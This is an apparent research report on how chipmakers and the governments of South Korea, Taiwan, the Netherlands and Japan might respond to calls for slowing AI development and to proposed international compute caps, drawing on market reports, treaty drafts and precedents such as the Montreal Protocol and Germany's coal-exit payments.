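Chip companies reported no matching fall in demand. *AI CEO들 "속도조절" 외치는데…반도체 현장은 "물량 더 달라"* (박, 2026) reported that Korean memory makers were still receiving requests for larger deliveries two days after the essay. An industry source told 박 there was no sign at all of customers trying to cut orders. The Chinese brokerage GF Securities found that factories, advanced packaging, memory and the boards beneath the chips were still in short supply.

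Three days later, 권 (2026) reached much the same conclusion in *앤스로픽이 던진 'AI 브레이크'…삼성·SK HBM 수요 흔드나*. Industry sources thought it was too early to see any change in demand for high-bandwidth memory (HBM). They were watching for cuts in data-center spending by Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta, and for lower production plans at Nvidia. South Korea's record chip exports in November suggest that no large cut followed, though much of what the country shipped by then would have been ordered before September.

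One reason analysts stayed calm was that they thought a slowdown was unlikely. Bank of America compared the AI companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, because they might all prefer a slower race but any company that slowed down first would fall behind. The bank dismissed the dispute as short-term noise. Deutsche Bank also found it hard to imagine companies holding back while their rivals kept investing.

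Some analysts also argued that slower model development need not reduce demand for chips, because demand for inference can grow even if new models arrive less often. Caixin's *全球芯片、AI股齐跌 Anthropic、OpenAI等呼吁放缓AI引发恐慌* (2026) reported the investment bank Bernstein's argument that slowing was not the same as pausing and that inference already drove most demand for AI chips, which were in short supply. A strategist at Tiger Brokers similarly expected the next phase of demand to depend less on how often developers trained new models and more on how intensively people used them.

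Anthropic's June post supports this second argument. Favaro and Clark expected large changes as existing models spread through the economy, even if AI capabilities stopped improving. They gave the example of a company of 100 people doing the work of 1,000 with AI assistance. If that happened widely, it would require a great deal of inference.

Yicai, the Chinese outlet that published 樊's article, also reported in August that OpenAI held back training of its most advanced models for two weeks because its safety systems could not keep up. A month later, customers were still asking memory makers for more chips. Two weeks is far too short to test the argument properly, but a developer evidently can interrupt its training with little noticeable effect on its suppliers.

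The argument is weaker over a longer period. Charu Chanana of Saxo, an investment bank, pointed out that investors had priced AI shares on the assumption that models would improve rapidly, as well as that demand would be strong. A model that stopped improving might attract new users for several years and then no more. Favaro and Clark suggested that if AI systems could fully build their own successors, the pace of progress would depend on how much computing power they had, or how quickly they found ways to use it more efficiently. Demand for chips could then become enormous. A speed limit designed to prevent such self-improvement would deprive chipmakers of that possible future market, even if it cost them nothing now.

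Chipmakers might accept a real limit on training if they were calm because they could sell just as many chips in a slower AI industry. If they were calm because they didn't believe anyone would slow down, they could strongly oppose a limit as soon as it looked likely. The September evidence fits both explanations. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s AI Warning May Weigh on Chips, But Trade Seen Intact* (2026) gathered similar forecasts before trading opened, with market watchers expecting only a brief fall because demand still exceeded supply. These forecasts were about chip shares, and nobody had yet asked the producers to give up any sales.

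### Supply contracts that run to 2030

Chipmakers also had contracts to reassure them. During 2026, the memory makers signed many long-term supply agreements, which commit both sides to set volumes. 박 compared the main ones:

- Samsung planned to sell 60–70% of its total memory output this way. By July it had signed agreements with five large data-center customers and was negotiating with five more AI customers.
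- SK hynix had signed agreements with about ten customers.
- Micron had 16 agreements, some running until 2030. Fourteen of them guaranteed a combined minimum of about $100 billion in revenue.
- SanDisk, an American flash memory maker, had committed about half of its supply for the 2027 financial year and about two thirds for 2028.

Samsung's figure is a target and may include contracts it has not yet signed. The companies have also published few details about prices, so a customer's promise to buy a certain volume may still leave the chipmaker exposed to falling prices.

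Micron's guaranteed minimum sales of $100 billion are fairly small compared with its current revenue. The company recently took in $41.46 billion in a single quarter. Spread over four years, the guarantee comes to $25 billion a year, or about 15% of revenue at that rate. Micron presumably expects its customers to buy much more than the minimum, but in a severe slump the guarantee would prevent only part of the damage.

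The agreements do protect chipmakers from a voluntary slowdown by the companies that proposed one. Korean industry sources believe Samsung's five signed customers are Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Meta and Oracle. Anthropic and OpenAI rent much of their computing power from companies like these. If Anthropic trained its next model more slowly, Amazon would still have to take the memory it had ordered and find another use for it.

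A legal limit could be different, because if a government prohibited new AI chips in data centers, customers might argue that the change in the law released them from their contracts. If the government capped chip production, Samsung might need to make the same argument to excuse its failure to deliver. Even if a contract remained valid, a memory maker might hesitate to enforce it against a customer it hoped to supply for the next twenty years.

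The agreements also make producers more dependent on growth. To deliver the promised volumes, they have to build factories that will operate long after the contracts end. A hypothetical factory that costs $20 billion and earns $4 billion a year after running costs needs five years to pay for itself. If a three-year contract covers 60% of its output, the contract guarantees $7.2 billion, and the other $12.8 billion depends on sales that no one has committed to. A compute cap in the fourth year would seriously threaten the owner.

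Samsung and SK hynix plan new chip plants in South Korea that would cost more than $500 billion in total, while Kioxia and SanDisk are investing over $31 billion in flash memory, 樊 reported. Chanana warned that memory makers could end up with too much capacity, including for HBM, if the new factories opened faster than demand grew. The agreements therefore probably make producers less worried about a slowdown in 2027 but more worried about one in 2030, when many factories will be new and the contracts that justified them will be ending.

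The contracts may also give the cloud companies a stronger reason to oppose limits. Under a strict freeze, Microsoft or Google might have to pay for memory it wasn't allowed to use. A Korean chipmaker that wanted to fight such a freeze would have rich American allies bound by the same contracts.

### Opposition in Washington

Trump rejected the September plan within two days. On 14 September, he telephoned Huang, who was on stage at a conference in the United States. Trump suggested that China might be involved in the campaign for a slowdown and promised not to let it happen, according to 권, and Huang agreed. The same day, Trump called warnings that AI would take over the world or destroy humanity a hoax. He said AI and data centers could be the strongest economic engine in history, more powerful than oil or gold.

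Huang told another conference the next day that safety was an engineering problem and that developers didn't have to choose between safety and speed. Nvidia has an interest in this view, since it sells most of the world's AI accelerators. But the companies calling for a slowdown have interests too. Michael Burry, an investor famous for betting against the American housing market before 2008, accused the big AI companies of using warnings about risk to hold back smaller competitors. Others suspected that the companies wanted to spend less on chips and data centers.

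That last suspicion is why competition law matters to chipmakers. If the largest users of AI chips agreed to develop models more slowly, they might also buy fewer chips and pay lower prices. Such an agreement among rivals could hurt Samsung much as an agreement among sellers hurts customers. Amodei asked for more freedom for AI companies to discuss safety together. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission, said such requests deserved great suspicion. 권 found no evidence that the safety debate had led companies to cut investment.

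The Trump administration objected mainly to slowing down, and it accepted some of the plan's less restrictive ideas. According to Amodei, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September, encourages measures similar to embedded evaluators. The White House also took steps toward a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

### What is known of the four governments' views

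Much less is known about official opinion in the four chip-producing economies. Neither 박 nor 권 quotes a South Korean minister or central banker on the September plan, although both describe Trump's reaction in some detail. 樊's account of the sell-off covers Korean, Japanese and Dutch companies but mentions only American politicians. These accounts are too few to show that the four governments stayed silent. Ministers may have commented in parliament or in interviews that received little attention abroad.

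On 4 June, South Korea's finance minister, Koo Yun-cheol, discussed market turmoil with the central bank's governor, Shin Hyun-song, and financial regulators. Anthropic published its post later that day, so the meeting could not have been a response to it, though it could easily be mistaken for one. Koo promised to act against excessive swings in the currency market. The officials blamed the turmoil on war in the Middle East and on foreign investors selling Korean shares after a long rise.

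Official forecasts are more informative. Taiwan's statistics office and the Bank of Korea had both seen the September plan when they raised their growth forecasts in November, and they still expected demand for chips to be stronger than before. The Bank of Korea's slump scenario includes delayed AI investment, but concern about safety is only one of many possible causes of such a delay.

If the governments did keep quiet, that wouldn't necessarily mean they would accept a slowdown. The American president had already rejected the idea, and Nvidia was arguing against it in public. South Korea or Taiwan could benefit from that opposition without joining it or offending anyone. Their chipmakers had another reason to be discreet, because the AI companies asking for a slower pace were also some of their most important customers, either directly or through cloud companies.

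## Could these countries block or enforce an international limit?

Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and Japan could delay an international limit on computing power and bargain over its terms. Probably none of them could stop a limit that the United States and China both wanted. The four would also struggle to impose a limit that the United States opposed, even if they all agreed on it.

The AI companies that called for a slowdown in 2026 did not ask chipmakers to produce less. Some researchers' draft international agreements go further and give a better idea of what the producers might one day have to accept or refuse.

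### What the proposals ask of chipmakers

The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that expects superintelligent AI to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with current methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. It would also require any group of AI chips more powerful than 16 H100s to be kept in a monitored data center.

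Four of its rules would apply directly to producers:

- Any factory that inspectors cannot monitor must stop making AI chips.
- A governing council may limit the world's yearly output of AI chips, leaving enough to replace old chips and expand modestly.
- No member may sell equipment for making AI chips, even to another member, without the council's unanimous approval.
- Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips or chipmaking equipment to countries outside the agreement.

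At first the council would have only two members, the United States and China. ASML would therefore need consent from both Washington and Beijing to sell an EUV machine to TSMC. Either government could block a new chip plant by refusing to approve its tools, even though the draft does not ban new plants.

The output limit could reduce producers' sales almost as much as a freeze on installed chips. A freeze would cut yearly sales by an estimated 89%, from 180% of the existing stock to 20%, enough only to replace old chips. If "modest" expansion meant 10% a year, sales would fall by 83%, to 30% of the stock. The council would not have to limit output, but South Korea's finance minister would have to plan for the possibility.

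Leaving would be even more expensive. A member could withdraw with 12 months' notice, but it would have to give up its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment or make them permanently unusable. Taiwan or South Korea would lose the most valuable part of its economy. A government with doubts would therefore have good reason to refuse to join.

The MIRI draft contains very little about producers' losses. It lists costs to industry and financial markets among the plan's drawbacks and suggests that governments might pay people who hand over their AI chips. It makes no similar suggestion for companies that would lose future chip sales.

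Other proposals mostly involve collecting information. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes that firms document every transfer and storage of chip components. Inspectors would use cameras, inventory audits and employee interviews to check that a factory had the capacity it claimed and wasn't making unauthorised chips. Chipmakers guard their production methods closely, so they would probably worry more about leaked secrets than about the paperwork.

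*How to Catch a GPU* compares the measures in eight proposals. The table gives its counts, and the right-hand column adds a rough estimate of each measure's cost to producers.

| Measure | Proposals with it, out of eight | Likely cost to producers |
|---|---|---|
| Registry of chip locations | 7 | Small; mostly a burden on chip owners |
| Tracking of chip production | 6 | Paperwork and some loss of secrecy |
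| Inspection of chip factories | 3 | Some disruption and loss of secrecy |
| Export controls on AI chips | 3 | Lost customers outside the agreement |
| Export controls on factory equipment | 2 | Lost tool sales |
| Caps on chip production | 2 | Possibly very large |

The most expensive measures for producers are thus among the least common. But *How to Catch a GPU* presents a complete halt to new chip production as the fallback if tracking fails, and calls it feasible because so few factories would have to stop. It assesses only technical feasibility and explicitly leaves out the commercial and sovereignty problems that would determine whether South Korea let anyone halt its factories.

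The proposals also differ in whether they give producers a vote. Anthony Aguirre, in *Keep the Future Human* (2023), wants the United States, China and every other country with advanced chip manufacturing to negotiate the agreement. The MIRI council could admit countries with particular leverage over AI, and because its main decisions require consensus, any country it admitted could veto them. A producer that had not been admitted could join the council's discussions only by invitation.

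### How a bottleneck helps both sides

*Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), by the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, describes how a country with authority over a central point in a network can monitor what passes through it and cut other countries off. Treaty designers want to use chip factories for both purposes, but the governments that host the factories can also withhold access to them.

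A government that opposed a cap on chip output could stop supplying chips, exceed the cap or keep inspectors out. Stopping supply would work against its own aim, because it would leave the world with even fewer AI chips. Other governments still couldn't ignore the threat, since a cutoff would also hurt people who buy phones and cars, and companies using AI in ways the treaty allowed. The threat would worry the strongest supporters of restricting AI least.

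Exceeding the cap would be harder than it sounds. An accelerator needs a processor, memory and packaging, so the scarcest of the three limits the number of finished chips:

finished accelerators = min(processors, HBM sets, packaging capacity)

Suppose each production step could supply 10 million accelerators a year, and a treaty caps output at 5 million. South Korea refuses to take part and raises its HBM production to 12 million sets. If Taiwan packages only 5 million, the world still gets 5 million accelerators, and Korean companies have 7 million sets of memory that nobody can use.

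A single cooperating country that controls an essential step could therefore enforce the cap on the others. A producer could escape the cap only by replacing every step that the cooperating countries control. South Korea comes closest, because Samsung makes both processors and HBM and can package them. But Samsung's foundry business is much smaller than TSMC's, and the company would still need Dutch machines and Japanese photoresist.

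The Netherlands could enforce a limit only slowly. If ASML stopped selling and servicing EUV machines, chipmakers could keep using the ones they already had, at least until the machines needed important repairs. No producer could take back the AI chips already sold.

Keeping inspectors out might damage an international limit the most, because China and the United States would each worry that the other was getting unrecorded chips. If South Korea kept them out, inspectors in Taiwan could still count Korean memory when it arrived for packaging. They would miss only what Samsung packaged at home or shipped elsewhere.

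The MIRI Technical Governance Team argues that an agreement could work without every country if its members controlled advanced chips, chip factories and access to cloud computing. By that argument, losing countries that only buy chips would be less of a concern than losing Taiwan, because a coalition without Taiwan would have little control over advanced chips.

### How long could a producer refuse?

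All four economies depend on the United States because their factories use American tools and American companies buy most of their AI chips. The foreign direct product rule already gives the US government a way to cut off a foreign chipmaker that disobeys.

The United States can also apply pressure through tariffs. In 2025 South Korea promised $350 billion of investment in the United States in return for a general tariff of 15% instead of 25%. A government that promised so much to lower a tariff by ten percentage points would think hard before defying Washington over chips. South Korea and Japan also host American troops and rely on American protection from North Korea and China. The Netherlands belongs to NATO, but it has the support of the rest of the European Union in a trade dispute, which may be one reason it has fought the MATCH Act so openly.

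The United States also depends on these economies for chips. When the Trump administration imposed broad tariffs in April 2025, it soon exempted most chips and computers, because American buyers had no good substitute. A threat to interrupt chip supply usually makes Washington cautious. Such a threat would do less to stop a compute cap, because an American government that wanted a cap would already have decided that it could accept fewer AI chips.

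Replacing an uncooperative producer would take years:

- For EUV machines, probably a decade or more. ASML delivered early versions to research centers in 2006, but chipmakers did not use EUV in mass production until about 2019.
- For advanced processors, at least several years. TSMC announced its Arizona plant in May 2020 and began volume production there in late 2024, even though it already knew how to make the chips.
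- For HBM, probably several years. Micron is the only large supplier outside South Korea, and it would have to expand several times over.

These delays would hurt a coalition that wanted to keep making chips under supervision, but one that only wanted fewer chips would have much less need for a replacement.

In July 2019, during a dispute over wartime forced labour, Japan began requiring separate licences to export three chemicals that South Korean chipmakers used, including EUV photoresist. Korean factories kept running while chipmakers drew on stocks, bought photoresist from a Japanese company's joint venture in Belgium and looked for local suppliers. Japan granted some licences before lifting the restrictions in March 2023, so the episode does not show what a complete ban would do. But it gave South Korea a lasting reason to buy elsewhere, and any producer that refused to supply would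 risk giving its customers the same reason.

### Taiwan's silicon shield

Taiwan has more to fear from a badly designed agreement than the other three, because it also relies on chips for security. The journalist Craig Addison popularised the argument in *Silicon Shield* (2001) that China has a reason not to attack Taiwan, and the United States has a reason to defend it, because both need its chips and a war would probably stop the factories. Tsai Ing-wen, then Taiwan's president, used the phrase "silicon shield" in a 2021 article in *Foreign Affairs*.

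There are good objections to this argument. China's leaders regard unification as a national mission and might accept enormous economic losses to achieve it. American export controls also keep China from buying Taiwan's best AI chips, so China has less to lose from a war than it otherwise would. As the United States grows more worried about relying on Taiwan, it tries harder to move production elsewhere. TSMC has promised to invest $165 billion in Arizona, and every plant there makes Taiwan slightly less indispensable.

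Jared McKinney and Peter Harris proposed in *Broken Nest* (2021) that Taiwan threaten to destroy TSMC's factories if China invaded. Taiwan would need such a threat only if its chip industry might not deter China by itself. Chips probably give both powers a reason for caution but seem unlikely to determine whether China attacks.

A strict compute cap would weaken Taiwan's "silicon shield", the protection it gets from other countries' dependence on its chips, by reducing how many chips the world needed from it. Yet an agreement could also strengthen the shield if the remaining production stayed on the island and both the United States and China relied on inspecting it. Taiwan's government might therefore accept a fairly low cap that kept production at home and oppose a higher one that moved some of it to Arizona, even if the higher cap would earn Taiwan more.

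#### Binding a government that few states recognise

Only about a dozen states recognise Taiwan's government, and China would almost certainly object if Taiwan signed a treaty as a state. The MIRI draft suggests copying the way Taiwan accepts nuclear inspections, which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) carries out under a three-way arrangement with Taiwan and the United States.

That precedent is encouraging. Taiwan's government signed the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968 and ratified it in 1970, before losing China's seat at the United Nations, so the draft is wrong to say Taiwan never signed. Inspections continued after most countries stopped recognising the government.

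The nuclear history also shows how much pressure Washington can apply. Taiwan secretly worked on nuclear weapons for years. In 1988, after a senior nuclear scientist defected to the United States, American officials forced Taiwan to end the program and shut down a research reactor. If Taiwan gave up a possible nuclear deterrent under American pressure, it would probably give up some chip sales too.

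Taiwan has accepted an output limit from an international body before. It takes part in Atlantic tuna management as a "fishing entity", a label that avoids the question of statehood. In 2005 the Atlantic tuna commission cut Taiwan's 2006 quota of bigeye tuna by about 70% because Taiwanese boats had been hiding illegal catches. Taiwan complied and scrapped many boats. Chips matter far more than tuna, but the legal problem is similar. More recently, Taiwan and the Netherlands agreed on joint chip research without diplomatic relations (Chuang 2026, *Taiwan-Netherlands launch four photonics R&D partnerships*).

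China's role would be a harder problem than Taiwan's legal status. Under the MIRI draft, China could block any purchase of equipment for making AI chips. Any Taiwanese government would struggle to accept a Chinese veto over its most important industry, and would find Chinese inspectors in TSMC's factories almost as unwelcome. An independent inspectorate and an automatic right to replace worn-out tools might help. Without such changes, Taiwan would have reason to resist a treaty even if it fully shared the fear of superintelligent AI.

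### Oil exporters in the climate talks

Oil exporters have spent three decades trying to weaken an international limit that would reduce their sales. Saudi Arabia and other oil exporters opposed majority voting in the UN climate talks in the mid-1990s, and countries never agreed on a voting rule. The talks therefore work by consensus, so a few countries can hold up a decision that nearly everyone else supports.

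Joanna Depledge concluded in *Striving for No* (2008) that Saudi Arabia had persistently obstructed climate negotiations. Its negotiators disputed agendas, objected to procedure and tied progress on other subjects to the losses that climate policy might cause oil exporters. Jon Barnett, Suraje Dessai and Michael Webber questioned the economic models behind those claimed losses in *Will OPEC Lose from the Kyoto Protocol?* (2004).

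Oil exporters delayed and weakened climate agreements but did not prevent them. Governments concluded the Kyoto Protocol in 1997 and the Paris Agreement in 2015. In 2023, the head of OPEC, the oil exporters' group, urged its members to reject any text aimed at fossil fuels, but countries at that year's climate summit still called for a transition away from them. Two years later, exporters helped keep a plan for that transition out of the summit's final decision, although more than 80 countries wanted one.

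Chip producers would find these tactics hard to copy, for several reasons:

- The United States and China could write a compute agreement between themselves, without a consensus rule that gave Taiwan or the Netherlands a veto.
- Saudi Arabia can find other customers if one country buys less oil. The chip producers are allies of their main buyer and rely on it for technology and, in most cases, defense.
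- A country burns oil once and soon needs more. An accelerator runs for years, so withholding new ones would hurt buyers gradually.
- Many countries produce oil, while inspectors could watch nearly all advanced chip production at a few sites.

OPEC limits its members' output to raise prices, while those members resist limits on demand. Chip producers might similarly welcome a cap they controlled but oppose one controlled by other governments.

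Oil exporters have also done best when the United States was on their side. In October 2025 countries were due to adopt a charge on shipping emissions at the International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency. The Trump administration threatened supporters with tariffs and other penalties. Saudi Arabia then proposed postponing the decision for a year, and won by 57 votes to 49. It might well have lost without American support. Chip producers that opposed a compute limit would probably need American help too.

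### What the four governments have signed

Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands have joined most of the big international statements on AI safety, but none of these statements limits computing power. Since December 2025, the three countries have also joined American-led agreements that treat growing AI demand as an opportunity.

| Agreement | Japan | South Korea | Netherlands | Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
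| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Signed | Signed | Signed | Absent |
| Seoul Declaration, May 2024 | Signed | Host; signed | Through the EU | Absent |
| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | Signed | Signed | Signed | Absent |
| Pax Silica Declaration | Signed December 2025 | Signed December 2025 | Signed June 2026 | Takes part without signing |
| San Francisco Declaration, November 2026 | Signed | Signed | Not among first ten signers | Not among first ten signers |

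The Seoul Declaration called for AI that is safe, innovative and inclusive. The next day, ministers from a larger group of countries, including the Netherlands, promised to help identify thresholds at which the most advanced models would pose severe risks without safeguards. Separately, sixteen companies in Seoul, including Samsung Electronics, promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds that they would set themselves. Samsung thus accepted in principle that some models should not be built, but its promise covered only the models it might build itself, not the memory it sold to other developers.

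*The Pax Silica Declaration by countries attending the Pax Silica Summit* (2025), as published by the Australian government, describes AI as "driving historic opportunity and demand" for energy, minerals and hardware. Its signatories also promise to cooperate in protecting sensitive technology from "undue access, influence, or control". That promise fits export controls well, but nothing in the text would restrict how much computing power the members themselves may build.

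The Netherlands attended the first Pax Silica summit without signing the declaration (The Korea Times, 2025), then signed on 23 June 2026 (Gore-Langton, *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs*, 2026). Taiwan attended the June summit as a non-signatory, TechNews reported. By August the declaration had 25 signatories (ITIF, *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution*, 2026).

At that summit, 35 governments signed a separate statement on AI opportunity that commits them to pro-growth policies over strict regulation, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge, said governments "should not approach AI primarily through the lens of restriction", according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026). Japan signed the statement, according to its Ministry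 of Foreign Affairs' *Participation of Senior Deputy Minister AKAHORI in the second "Pax Silica Summit"* (2026).

Japan's signing of Pax Silica is the clearest sign that any of the four prefers growth to restriction. But it is weak evidence of how Japan would respond to a compute cap, because joining required little and pleased an important ally. Bean notes in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* that critics call the agreement non-binding, unfocused and centered on American interests. If a later American president wanted a limit, the same governments could sign a statement supporting one, and the group's regular meetings might make the limit easier to negotiate.

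In November 2026 Japan and South Korea signed the San Francisco Declaration, which aims to prevent unauthorised transfers and misuse of sensitive AI technology. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) lists ten signers. Japan and South Korea are evidently willing to help control who gets AI technology, but no government seems to have asked them to accept a limit on total computing power.

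### Who could stop a limit?

A joint American and Chinese limit looks unlikely. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for discussing AI safety (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). In November, Xi called for cooperation on safety, while Trump rejected global regulation (Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). The US treasury secretary said they did agree that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026), but that promise wouldn't reduce chipmakers' sales.

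If both presidents changed their minds, a producer acting alone could do little to stop them. The United States could withhold tools, customers and protection. China could also apply pressure, since it bought a quarter of South Korea's exports in November 2026. The main risk would be delay, because Taiwan could insist on guarantees against Chinese interference and South Korea could argue about quotas. A few months of argument might matter a great deal if AI was advancing quickly.

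The four producers would be much harder to overrule if they acted together, because they control nearly every essential step of chip production. But they would want different things. A freeze on factory capacity might enrich Korean memory makers while sharply cutting ASML's orders, and Taiwan would care about security as well as sales. Washington and Beijing could offer each of them a separate deal.

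If the United States wanted a limit and China refused, the producers would have more bargaining power. The limit would work much like an export control, and Washington would need their help to keep chips and chipmaking tools from China. They have usually given that help, after negotiating exemptions or writing their own rules. China's own chip industry would be a greater threat to a long-lasting limit than the producers, because it could grow outside the limit.

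If the United States opposed a limit, it would probably fail, even if China supported it. The Netherlands and Taiwan could physically restrict the supply of AI chips, but the United States could respond by imposing tariffs, cutting off American tools or threatening to withdraw military support. Taiwan would be very unlikely to side with China against the United States. A chip-producing country that disliked the limit could stay quiet and let the United States defeat it.

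## What could persuade the producers to accept limits?

A limit on computing power would probably last longer if chip producers wanted it, or at least didn't lose much from it. Other governments could reduce the losses, pay for them, or wait until the producers had less to lose. Other industries offer two useful precedents. In 1986 the largest maker of ozone-destroying chemicals began to support restrictions on them, and since 2020 Germany has promised billions of euros to the owners and regions that are giving up coal power.

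### Why DuPont changed sides

Manufacturers once used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs destroy the ozone layer, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light. The American company DuPont, which had nearly a quarter of the world's production capacity, resisted most regulation for the next decade. DuPont explained in a position statement that it had expected any damage to be gradual, leaving time for more research, and that world production had not been growing.

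In September 1986 DuPont announced that it would support an international limit on CFCs. A year later, governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, which required members to halve CFC production from its 1986 level. The discovery of a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica had alarmed the public, and DuPont expected strict American rules if there was no treaty. Profit mattered too, as Maxwell and Briscoe argue in *There's Money in the Air* (1997).

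CFCs had become a poor business. American companies had stopped using them in spray cans, which left DuPont and its rivals with too many factories, and prices had barely kept up with inflation for more than a decade. DuPont had spent about $70 million on research into substitutes in the late 1970s, according to Falkner's *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (2005), but customers wouldn't pay more while cheap CFCs were still legal. A worldwide limit would remove that obstacle. Producers expected the substitutes to sell for 5 to 10 times as much as CFCs, and only a few large companies could make them.

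Customers could afford the higher price. If a $500 refrigerator contained $2 worth of CFCs, a substitute ten times as expensive would add $18 to the price, or less than 4%.

The Montreal Protocol let people keep their food cold with chemicals other than CFCs, but AI chips have no equivalent substitute. A compute limit aims to reduce the activity itself, so a product that did the same work would defeat the limit's purpose. AI memory is also extremely profitable, while CFCs barely made money. The main similarity is that a few large companies dominate production, so treaty negotiators would need to persuade only those few.

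### Trade penalties and the ozone fund

The Montreal Protocol gave countries an economic reason to join by restricting members' trade with non-members. Under UNEP's *Article 4*, members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members in 1990 and stop exporting to them in 1993. A country that obeyed the limits without joining could still trade. These rules also protected producers inside the treaty from rivals outside it. Maxwell and Briscoe report that DuPont's support had depended on American officials making sure that European companies would gain no advantage.

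Similar rules would be powerful for chips, because an accelerator crosses several borders before anyone can use it. A South Korean memory maker outside an agreement would lose its Taiwanese packagers and American customers. But if the United States stayed outside, the same rules would cut the members off from their biggest market.

Poorer countries also objected, because they didn't want to pay to solve a problem they had hardly caused. Rich countries consumed more than 80% of CFCs. In 1990 the rich countries agreed to create a fund for poorer ones. By 2025 they had pledged $5.14 billion and the fund had approved $4.49 billion in spending, according to the Multilateral Fund's *Pioneering environmental change*. The fund has helped 144 countries through projects such as training technicians and customs officers.

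A fund of that size would do little for chipmakers. Samsung's estimated 2026 bonus pool for its chip workers is about $26 billion, five times what the ozone fund's donors pledged in 35 years, before adjusting for inflation. Replacing half the chip division's expected profit would cost around $120 billion a year. A fund could realistically pay for retraining or some abandoned equipment, but not for most of the lost profit.

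### Germany's payments for coal

Germany passed a law in 2020 to end coal power by 2038 at the latest. It planned to pay €4.35 billion to the two main companies that burn lignite, or brown coal, according to EU Reporter's *Commission approves €2.6 billion state aid to RWE for early closure* (2023). RWE, in the west, will receive €2.6 billion in instalments by 2030. LEAG, in the east, can receive up to €1.75 billion for closure costs, employee support and lost profits, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission approves up to €1.75 billion German measure to support LEAG*. LEAG will close its plants in stages between 2028 and 2038.

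The German government separately promised up to €40 billion for transport, research and new industries in the coal regions, about nine times what it promised the owners. Similar spending would suit Eindhoven, where one company dominates the local economy. It would suit South Korea less, because most of its chip production is near Seoul, the region that probably needs new industries least.

The payments to owners were also small by the standards of the chip industry. ASML earns more than €4.35 billion in a good quarter. Germany could value its lignite plants fairly easily because they were already operating and had a limited future. Critics argued that rising carbon prices would have closed many of them anyway. Chipmakers would want compensation for growth that has not happened yet, which is harder to estimate. Taiwan's statistics office raised its 2026 growth forecast by more than two percentage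 points between August and November, so a payment based on expected profits could be out of date before anyone signed the agreement.

Compensation can also be slow. EU law generally prohibits state aid unless there is an economic justification, as DW's *EU approves Germany's payments for early coal exit* (2023) explains. Germany agreed terms with the companies in 2021, but the European Commission didn't clear the last part until November 2025, according to *November 2025* (2025). The Dutch government would probably also need the Commission's approval to compensate ASML.

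### Six ways to reduce the losses

Compensation is only one option. The table compares six by who would bear the cost and which producers would benefit most.

| Method | Who would bear the cost | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|
| Slow phase-in | People exposed to AI's risks in the meantime | Owners of new factories in South Korea and Taiwan; ASML |
| Guaranteed purchases | Governments that want the limit | South Korea, because its income depends on memory prices |
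| Output quotas | Chip buyers | South Korea and Taiwan |
| Compensation fund | Taxpayers or AI companies | Toolmakers in the Netherlands and Japan |
| Exemptions | People who wanted a stricter limit | Inference: South Korea and Taiwan; non-AI chips: all four |
| Verifiable hardware | Data-center owners | Taiwan and South Korea; perhaps Japanese test-equipment makers |

#### Phase-in and guaranteed purchases

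A slow phase-in gives owners time to recover what they have spent. The $20 billion factory in the earlier example takes five years to pay for itself, so a limit that closed it after three would leave its owner $8 billion short. But AI would keep growing during the phase-in. The computing power of chips sold each quarter has been doubling every nine months, and at that pace it would be 16 times as high after three years. A ceiling that tightened gradually from the first year would prevent much of this growth but give factory owners less relief.

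With a purchase guarantee, a government promises to buy a set quantity of chips or to pay the difference if the price falls below a floor. If the floor for a memory chip is $30 and the market price falls to $20, a guarantee on a billion chips costs $10 billion. The guarantee should cover only a fixed quantity, or companies would have reason to make chips nobody needed. Buying AI accelerators would undermine the limit unless the government stored them or put them in monitored data centers. Guaranteeing the price of ordinary memory would avoid that problem.

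#### Quotas and a fund

Output quotas can make producers richer by keeping chips scarce, but politicians may take the extra profit. The Los Angeles Times' *EPA Urges Curbs on Profits From Ozone Treaty* reported that the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated the Montreal Protocol's limits could give CFC makers $7.2 billion in added profits. The agency proposed charging fees or auctioning production rights. DuPont said it expected no windfall and warned that the charges would slow its work on substitutes. Congress taxed the chemicals anyway, raising $360 million in 1990, according to ILSR, an American research group. Samsung and TSMC would have reason to expect similar charges or taxes, especially since their customers include some of the world's richest companies.

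An output ceiling might enrich memory makers while cutting orders for ASML and Tokyo Electron. Governments could auction the right to sell chips and put the proceeds into a fund to compensate the toolmakers. In the earlier hypothetical example of a 10% cut in output, the auction would raise $54 billion, about twice what ASML would lose if its revenue fell by half. However, South Korea and Taiwan would have to give up most of their gains from the ceiling, so a fund that persuaded the Netherlands to accept limits could lead them to withdraw their support.

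#### Exemptions and verifiable chips

Exempting chips for phones and cars would be fairly simple and would protect much of the demand for lithography machines and photoresist. Exempting chips for inference is harder. One approach is to allow only chips that exchange data slowly with each other, because large training runs depend on fast connections. The US export controls of October 2022 used such a rule, and Nvidia designed the H800 to comply with it. But DeepSeek then trained its V3 model on about 2,000 H800s.

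Inference and training are also becoming harder to separate. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a problem and learns from the successful ones. Producing those attempts is inference, so data centers exempted from limits for inference could do much of the computation for training.

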